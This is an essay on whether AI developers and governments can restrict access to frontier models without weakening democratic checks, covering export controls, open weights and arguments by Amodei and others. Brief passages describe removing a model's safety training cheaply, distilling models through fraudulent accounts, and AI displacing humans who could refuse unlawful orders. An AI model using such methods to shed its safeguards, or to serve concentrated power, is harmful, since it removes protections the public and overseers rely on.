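# Can AI developers control access to advanced AI without weakening democratic checks on power?

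## What it means to control access, to own AI, and to check power

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company was switching off both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this as the only way to be sure of complying. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 came back about two weeks later.

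Access control in AI is any rule or technical measure that determines who may use a model, for what, and with which safeguards. It is political because only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and because governments have begun to make access decisions for those companies. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez divide the debate into two camps. One wants to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states and malicious users. The other fears the power that restricting access leaves with a few companies, and sees freely available models as a counterweight. Both camps appeal to democracy but often mean different things by it.

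### Weights, closed and open models, and compute

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer, and customers send requests to the developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, distinguishes more levels of access: models that no outsider can use, models available only through one app, models that other people's software can query, models that customers can also fine-tune (train further on their own data) through the developer's service, and several kinds of downloadable model. For access control, the most important difference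 is whether a model can be downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, advise against calling open-weight models "open source", because many releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch.

A copy of a model's weights is of little use without compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The chip maker AMD (2026) put the file at about 1.56 terabytes, roughly fifty times the memory of a good laptop, and ran the model on eight data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* concluded that relatively few organisations could run it at scale. Anyone with a personal computer can run some small open-weight models, but not the strongest ones.

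A few companies also own most of the hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A company that controls access to a model may therefore depend on a supplier that controls access to chips.

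### The gatekeeper's levers

A gatekeeper is the person or body that makes an access decision, whether a company or a government. The gatekeeper of a closed model has six main ways to control access.

| Lever | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding release | Keep the model in-house or give it to a chosen few | Gone for this model, still there for the next one |
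| Vetting users | Ask for identity, nationality or purpose | Gone |
| Blocking some requests | Train the model to refuse; filter prompts and answers | The developer's filters are gone; trained refusals stay until someone removes them |
| Monitoring | Log use and look for abuse | Gone for private copies |
| Charging | Set prices and usage limits | Survives only as a licence term |
| Revoking access | Close one account, or switch the model off for everyone | Gone, though websites can stop hosting the file |

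Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the losses apply to each downloaded copy. A developer that publishes weights and also sells a hosted version keeps all its means of controlling the hosted version, but it can't stop a customer it has turned away from getting the same model elsewhere.

Blocking is the least clear-cut row. Refusals that a developer trains into a model are copied along with its weights, but users can remove them cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of compute. Some users will therefore run a modified model that the developer's pre-release safety tests did not cover. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects better against harmful retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as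 ten times as effective as defences added afterwards, though it may reduce some useful abilities.

Developers of open-weight models have only weak substitutes for central monitoring. They can embed watermarks in a model's output or fingerprints in the model itself, and they can watch for abuse of their own hosted services and of modified versions that people post publicly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that these techniques do not make up for the loss of a central point from which to observe use.

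The developer still has a legal claim. The licence that Moonshot AI attached to Kimi K3 lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, but a business that sells access to such models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue must first sign a separate agreement. Terms like these bind a company that a court can reach, but do much less against a foreign army. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can also take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved.

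A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but publication is irreversible. A model can also become public without the developer's consent. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week someone leaked them to the public (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023, *Democratising AI*).

### Four meanings of distributed ownership

Seger and colleagues found AI companies using "democratisation" for at least four goals: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, a wider spread of the profits, and a wider say in decisions about it. "Distributed ownership" can also mean several things, including holding copies of weights, compute, shares in the developer, or votes over the developer's decisions, and having one of these does little to provide the others.

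Someone with a copy of the weights can inspect the model, retrain it for a neglected language, run it on private data without sending that data to anyone, and keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or comes under government pressure. But having the weights doesn't give them a right to the next model or the hardware to run this one.

Someone with compute can run any model whose weights are available, train new models if they have the data and skill, and rent capacity to others or refuse to. This gives them power over developers, but compute alone does not give them access to a closed model's weights.

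Shares carry a claim on profits and, for most classes of stock, a vote for directors in proportion to money invested. A teacher whose pension fund holds stock in an AI company gains if the company does well, but has no more access to its models than any other customer. A developer can also share profits without giving the recipients shares or a say in its decisions. For example, Seger and colleagues describe a proposed "Windfall Clause", under which a developer would bind itself to donate part of its profits once they passed a substantial fraction of world economic output, such as 1%.

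*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) uses "democratic AI" to mean that people have an equal voice in collective decisions, and expressly distinguishes this from making AI "open and accessible". Voters may well decide to restrict a model, so a more democratic decision can reduce access. A company can also expand access without a democratic decision, by publishing a model's weights without asking anyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that open-sourcing does less to democratise influence over governance than it does for the other three kinds of democratisation. Open-sourcing shifts some influence from the big developers to other researchers and programmers, but very little to the public.

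So evidence that many people hold copies of a model does not show that they can stop a powerful actor. That depends on what else constrains the actor.

### The checks that dependence on AI could change

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even against resistance. A check on power is anything that lets others find out, contest, block or reverse what the actor does. Seven checks matter here, and AI could plausibly strengthen or weaken each of them.

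Elections work because a government that strays too far from what voters want can lose office. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how elections could continue on schedule but give voters less influence, because a state that needs less human cooperation and can predict and pre-empt unrest has less reason to make concessions. However, a good AI assistant could help voters work through a budget or a politician's record that few people now have time to read.

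*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could make legal tools cheap enough for people who cannot now afford them, which would help ordinary people use the courts to check power. However, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that if AI agents enforce every rule perfectly, people who want to challenge a law may be penalized before they get a hearing, and whoever controls the agents will gain legal power that no official has had before.

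Legislatures have to know what the executive is doing. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that they often lack both the access and the capacity to oversee government use of AI, much of which is secret. Expertise is also a problem, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. AI could help a small committee staff read a million pages of records, but only if the committee can obtain them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) therefore proposes independent oversight bodies with subpoena power.

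A free press depends on readers being able to tell reporting from manufactured stories. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. One case is weak evidence of a trend, though others could copy the method cheaply. AI can also help reporters, who can use a model on a newsroom's own machines to search leaked documents without showing them to an outside company.

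Competition restrains a company when its customers can switch to a better product. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 put pressure on prices. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware listed Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

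Being able to leave a supplier is a separate check on its power, because a customer may be stuck even when rivals exist. A hospital that has built its records system around one model cannot replace it quickly. Having a stored copy of an open-weight model, and hardware to run it, makes leaving easier. Governments can be stuck as well. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who still sign the orders, while their AI infrastructure determines which orders are feasible.

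Refusal by soldiers, officials and workers is the oldest of these checks and looks the most vulnerable, because an actor who can hand the work to loyal AI systems needs fewer people to agree. Forethought points to the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 and probably prevented something worse. Stead and Hobbs apply the same point to companies, whose leaders have so far needed the cooperation of boards and senior executives. Training AI systems to refuse plainly unlawful orders might preserve part of the check, but whoever controls the training would decide which orders the systems refuse. Wide access does not obviously help here either. Citizens with their own copies of a model can sue, publish and switch suppliers more easily, but an automated army would still not need soldiers who could refuse orders.

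### Four relations that one policy can pull apart

The word "democracy" hides several pairs of actors in this debate:

- A democracy and a foreign autocracy, where the issue is which state has the stronger capabilities.
- A state and its citizens, where it is what the government can do to people and what they can do about it.
- A state and a developer, where it is whether law can bind the company, and also whether the company can refuse the government.
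- A developer and the public, where it is what terms a private company can impose on everyone who depends on its models.

Publishing a frontier model's weights reduces the developer's power over the public, but it also gives the model to foreign autocracies, and to domestic police as much as to citizens. A government order to deny foreigners access to frontier models may widen a democracy's lead over its rivals. But it also increases the government's power over the developer, and it doesn't protect citizens if their own government uses the same models against them.

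Confidentiality is a less obvious case. Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data on how officials use the models. This keeps secrets from foreign spies, but it also means that one of the few outsiders able to observe what the state does to its citizens can no longer do so. A claim that a policy is "good for democracy" is hard to assess without knowing which of these relations the policy improves and who loses as a result.

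### A three-part test

Three questions apply to any decision about access to advanced AI: who is excluded, who makes the decision, and who can learn of it, contest it and reverse it.

The first question has a formal answer and a practical one, which can differ widely. For example, although the June order named foreign nationals, all the customers lost access.

Toh and Jain describe three options for who decides which users can access which models. Developers can decide under their own published frameworks, which is fast but lacks outside verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries more authority but is slower. Toh and Jain recommend the third option, in which an independent evaluation body certifies decisions against published criteria. That body would still need someone to appoint it, fund it and overrule it when it is wrong.

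The third question, what it means to check power, matters most. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain it while that can still change the outcome. The paper adds that a record of who decided what provides only answerability, because accountability also requires that an explanation of the decision can lead to a correction or a penalty. A published rule with no appeal therefore meets only one part of the test.

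If a gatekeeper wrongly cuts off access, a successful challenge can restore it, although customers will have lost weeks of use. But nobody can recall published weights, so any challenge to publishing them has to come before release.

Companies face the same questions as governments. In June, Anthropic objected that a power to block unsafe models belongs in a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Asawa and Gonzalez make a similar complaint about developers, who decide which outside researchers may examine a model, when they may do so, and how much of the evaluation the public sees.

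## The argument that democracies should keep frontier AI from rival states

The case for restricting access is easiest to make when a democracy is withholding AI from a foreign autocracy. Dario Amodei set out one of the fullest versions of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that received the June order. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until its rivals did better by joining than by competing. Amodei called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991". He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy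 on its own, since better surveillance and propaganda help autocrats.

Three texts from 2026 turn the sketch into a programme. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, describes the dangers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), from May, deals with competition between the US and China, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, makes the coalition a policy proposal. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

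1. AI will soon be a dominant source of military and economic power.
2. Powerful AI frees autocrats from their dependence on human enforcers.
3. Democracies can hold a lead in AI by controlling compute.
4. Democracies will use that lead better than autocracies would.
5. So democracies should restrict the supply of advanced AI, and of the means to build it, to rival autocracies.

### What the premises rest on

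Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years. In the June essay he imagines 100 million such AI workers, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, making drones, intelligence work, and so on. He suggests that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anthropic's nearest real example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

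Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane those people will be. Amodei lists four ways AI could remove this constraint: swarms of armed drones, surveillance that reads everyone's communications and identifies the disloyal, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most because China has strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.

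Compute is central to the argument because China is short of it. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and meaningfully lags only in compute. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity, over ten times what the US added. But Chhabra said the best US-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and are produced in far larger numbers. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to compound, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms, and use the resulting models to build the next ones.

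Anthropic gives the least support for the claim that democracies would use the lead better. It argues in its paper that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for using it, and that this responsibility should rest with elected governments. This is presumably because voters and courts can correct an elected government, which is true only while those checks work.

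### How the restriction would work

The US began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, and tightened the chip controls in each of the next three years, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The equipment controls are meant to stop China from making its own substitutes for the chips it cannot buy. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Anthropic wants tighter limits on the older generation of machines and on their servicing. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists several pending bills meant to preserve the US lead, including the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Amodei calls a good first step.

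Chinese companies have found ways around these controls. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, using chips they could not import. Anthropic wrote in May that US export law covered the sale of a chip but not remote access to it.

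A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rented chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips,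 a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The public may comment until 19 January 2027.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, gets around chip controls in a different way. Anthropic alleges that labs in China open thousands of fraudulent accounts with US developers, collect the models' answers in bulk, and train on them, which gives them near-frontier ability at a fraction of the cost. It asks Congress to make clear that this is illegal and asks the government to punish it and help American labs share information about it. Chip controls and measures against distillation support each other, since a lab still needs a good deal of compute to distil a large model. Enforcement is harder than with chips because a single question from a distiller can look exactly like one from a paying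 customer, so the developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

Amodei's coalition would extend these measures to allies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Membership would start with like-minded democracies and expand to any country willing to meet the standards, ideally to the whole world.

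### What Anthropic's figures measure

| Figure in *2028* | What it measures | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 24 months | How long China would take to match the abilities of new US frontier models in 2028 | It is a goal that depends on the policies Anthropic wants. In May 2026 Anthropic put the actual lead at "at least several months" |
| 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | The computing power of the chips Huawei makes, as a share of Nvidia's, in total processing performance | It is a projection from two companies' product plans, and leaves out other makers, existing stocks, and smuggled or rented chips |
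| About 11 times | US access to compute compared with that of China's whole AI sector | It is one study's estimate, and assumes that the US tightens its controls |

The two compute figures differ because they measure different things. The 4% figure, which would put Nvidia 25 times ahead of Huawei, compares the two companies' output, while the other compares how much compute two countries can use. Neither figure shows how many months of lead the extra compute would provide.

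Some early evidence suggests that the restrictions have an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters in November. That model is late, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule requires licences. Longer intervals between releases would tend to increase a developer's lag behind the frontier, but would not necessarily do so.

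### Whether a better model makes a stronger country

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he asks what the lead is in, how large it has to be, and how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Chhabra's testimony. He told the senators that China's manufacturing and defence base is more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large, so China may be far better placed to use powerful AI.

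Anthropic argues that better models speed up research on chips, materials and weapons, so a lead in AI spreads to other technologies. It concedes that model intelligence is not enough, and that China could gain the advantage with slightly weaker models if it adopted them faster. This argument is more convincing for a large lead than for a small one. Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen assumes a three-year lead, while Anthropic thinks good policy might secure a lead of one or two years.

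The argument that a lead would limit repression inside China is weaker still. If an American model of 2028 were good enough to run an automated police state, China would have an equivalent by 2029 or 2030 even in Anthropic's favourable scenario. Police and censors also may not need the best model. In Xinjiang, Anthropic's own example, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications without a frontier model. Denying chips could therefore help other countries defend themselves against China, but for people inside China it would mostly delay repression with more capable AI. Amodei would use that delay to build an international taboo against AI-enabled repression, and argues that some forms of it should count as crimes against humanity.

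### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

If China cannot buy American chips, it has more reason to make its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used a version of this argument to persuade President Trump to lift a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang argued that America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips than if it has none. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also argued for keeping China dependent on imported chips, but by limiting its access to the inputs needed to make its own. Amodei would deny China both the chips and the chipmaking equipment. He likens selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

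Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra and his interviewer agree that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, should be compared with where it would be without controls. The interviewer thinks it would be further along than Intel is today. Nobody can test that, but Chinese executives do describe the controls as a serious handicap. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, saying in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and that money was not. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, are also short of capital, so better access to chips would not close the whole gap.

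A shortage of compute can also push developers to build more efficient models. While its larger model was on hold, Z.AI released one with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Anthropic says such innovations are real but so far too small to make up for the lack of compute.

Amodei's best reply is that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years. If he is right, it matters little whether China has a strong chip industry by the late 2030s. If powerful AI takes much longer, export controls could give the US an early lead but later leave it facing a competitor that no longer depends on it. Much of the disagreement over the controls is therefore about when powerful AI will arrive.

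### Whether exclusion intensifies the race

Anthropic argues that close competition makes developers careless. If Chinese labs are only months behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would allow more caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for developers to improve their models more slowly, but still maintains that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers.

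But China would react too. The 2024 essay anticipates that adversaries will eventually "give up competing with democracies". A government that expects this has reason to spend more on AI, steal more AI technology and test its systems less. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, it is not obvious that the US would still control it.

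A lead over China also does not reduce competition among American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be two years ahead of every Chinese lab and still be racing each other, and Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. The lead gives the companies time to be cautious, but it takes domestic rules, or an agreement among them, to make them use the time for that.

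Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the US is far ahead. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections covered rivals as well as friends. He argues that a pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that inspectors have to be able to look where the risk is. He admits this is hard, and talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the US rejected the draft. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, because dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either. The two therefore partly agree, though Ryan would include rivals from the start and Amodei would mostly have them join later, on the coalition's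 terms.

### The view from outside the coalition

Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) reports little criticism beyond what is in its title, and Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own interest in the quarrel. Countries that belong to neither camp have a more substantial complaint. Ryan notes that the developing world appears in Amodei's June essay only as a recipient of benefits, although many poorer countries have weak cyber defences and health systems that could not cope with a surge of patients. On an 80,000 Hours podcast, the policy analyst Anton Leicht said that countries without their own frontier models will, by default, bear all the risks of AI and get very few of the benefits.

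The November rule gives them a further reason to worry. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users with US headquarters. The stated reason for the requirements is the risk of diversion to China. Brazil is a large democracy, yet a Brazilian company there needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American company in Brazil can receive without one. The rule therefore falls short of a coalition whose members share chips freely because they are democracies.

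Some of these countries have bargaining power. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) in Cambridge points out that middle powers hold different parts of the supply chain, and that ASML's machines could be used to cut any country off from advanced chips. The US therefore can't carry out the strategy alone, so its allies may have a check on how it uses its lead.

### Whether the leading democracy stays one

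Amodei takes seriously the objection that democracies could also misuse AI. In January he ranked democracies with strong AI second among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies with large data centres. He compares democracies to an immune system that the world needs against autocracy but that can turn on the body. He also writes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

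The magazine Current Affairs makes a much harsher version of this criticism. It objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying AI to the US military under a president it calls an "unhinged imperialist". The language is polemical, but the problem would remain under any president, because the argument's premise about democracies has to hold for as long as their lead lasts, through several elections and regardless of who wins them.

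The argument's other premises make this worse. Amodei fears that powerful AI could make repression nearly impossible to reverse, and that the leading country's advantage might reinforce itself. Both dangers would apply equally to a democracy that decayed while it was ahead, so a mistake about who should have AI would do more harm the more power AI confers.

In reply, Amodei proposes limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home, such as a ban on domestic mass surveillance. His coalition would also require its members to reject AI-powered repression. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the June essay names no body that could suspend the US, which would supply many of the chips. The premise can still hold if it is narrowed to the claim that the US is less likely than the CCP to abuse a lead. That is a reason to prefer a US lead to a Chinese one,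 but it does not show that any leader would be safe without checks at home.

### The proposer's interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to regulate, while preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a $30 trillion market. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* notes that Washington's policy of expanding AI at home and hindering China paralleled the industry's lobbying. In the future Anthropic recommends, Chinese AI companies win hardly any customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, which would help Anthropic's sales.

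*Dario Amodei at Davos* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, which suggests that the company gains little from the restrictions today, though it may gain a great deal later if cheap Chinese models keep improving. Anthropic also gives up some revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers. People who do not work for Anthropic make a similar case, including Feith (2026) in testimony to the Senate banking committee. Huang, who argues for selling chips, has a commercial interest too, because he sells them. An interest in the conclusion doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check Anthropic's figures and to want somebody else to make the decision.

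### From denying a state to choosing among citizens

Even if the argument survives all these objections, it still concerns only foreign states. A chip control stops a supplier from sending servers to a company in Shenzhen, but it doesn't change which American models a nurse in Ohio can use. None of the five steps requires an American company to decide which Americans may use its best model. The November rule kept the two matters separate by tightening the controls on chips while removing, as Morrison Foerster notes, the export classification for model weights that an earlier rule had created.

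Two of the measures do affect people at home. Keeping a model's abilities from Beijing means not publishing its weights, so domestic users cannot have their own copy, though all of them can still be customers. Preventing distillation means checking users' accounts and watching for bulk copying. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities with headquarters in China or another restricted region. In these cases the developer refuses service because of foreign control or copying, and does not have to judge a citizen's profession, purpose or politics.

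To justify choosing which citizens get access, a company needs the further premise that some of them would do grave harm with the model. Amodei argues for this separately in the January essay, and his argument doesn't depend on China having an AI industry. Until now, he writes, the people able to release a plague have mostly been trained virologists with careers to lose, while the people who might want to release one have lacked the skill. An AI model that walks anyone through the process would give them that ability.

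Even so, the argument supports blocking certain help for everyone before it supports choosing which users can get it. Anthropic already runs filters that block answers related to biological weapons, at close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Choosing among users makes sense only if the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, as is often true in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. The developer must then be able to tell dangerous users from legitimate ones without shutting out too many of the latter, and someone must be able to correct its mistakes.

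Amodei gives reasons to doubt that a company should do this alone. AI companies are fourth on his list of actors to fear, and in June he wrote that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He also explains that people under an AI-equipped autocracy would struggle to overthrow it because they would have no powerful AI of their own. That is also a reason to care whether citizens of a democracy have access to powerful AI. The June essay partly addresses this by proposing that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them.

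## The argument that widely held AI preserves checks on governments and companies

Amodei proposes that people facing their government should have AI as capable as the government's. This applies an older idea, that ordinary people are freer when the tools of power are cheap. The best-known version is George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945. Orwell wrote that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that when the weapon is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and muskets and rifles inherently democratic. Even the breech-loading rifle, though fairly complex, was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers and Abyssinians could fight for their independence. Orwell thought the only three or four countries able to make the atomic bomb would probably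 leave each other alone and use it to threaten people who could not retaliate.

He qualified the rule in two ways that bear on AI. A simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". And cheap weapons make people harder to rule without necessarily making them safe. A bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have "plunged us back into barbarism".

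AI is hard to place on Orwell's scale because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing and running them can take anything from a phone to a data centre. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) said that ChatGPT looked like a tank when it appeared in 2022. By 2025 he saw reasons to hope that language models would end up more like muskets, because more companies could build them and compressed versions could do useful work on local machines. Kimi K3 has features of both, since anyone may download it but few can run it.

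### Howard, Konwinski and Gladstein

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and full version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a proposal for licensing frontier developers. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee would have to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full model, which they could retrain, study and use to build the next one. Everyone who wants power would then have a reason to join the company, steal its weights or train a rival model. Howard expects a society of "haves", including governments, big companies and organised crime, and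 "have-nots" who can use AI only through restricted services. He would regulate risky uses of AI rather than its development.

Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) puts the cost of training a top model in the billions of dollars, whereas Howard thought a large company could do it for about $100 million. So power may concentrate even without a licensing law, and hardware is a more promising place to apply controls than Howard allowed. He thought limits on compute were impossible to enforce because gamers could pool their graphics cards.

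Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and he rejects openness at all costs. But he criticizes Anthropic for assuming it had the right to adopt a policy, since dropped, that could quietly worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where scientists need the consent of a few private companies, and wants a well-funded research commons as an alternative.

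Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI at the Human Rights Foundation, is more worried about autocrats. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), he imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her queries, a government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her queries stay there. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which he says excludes billions of people. His argument concerns the relation between an autocracy and its own citizens, where the case for export controls was weakest.

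### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Kimi K3's release alarmed some US officials, who reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that the leading sellers of closed models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were not among them.

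Two of them soon signed the letter. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed by the next day, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google had signed by 27 July. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

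The signatories argue that open weights spur competition, protect customers from lock-in, let outsiders find flaws, and give defenders models comparable to those of attackers. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He disagreed mainly about safety, denying that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

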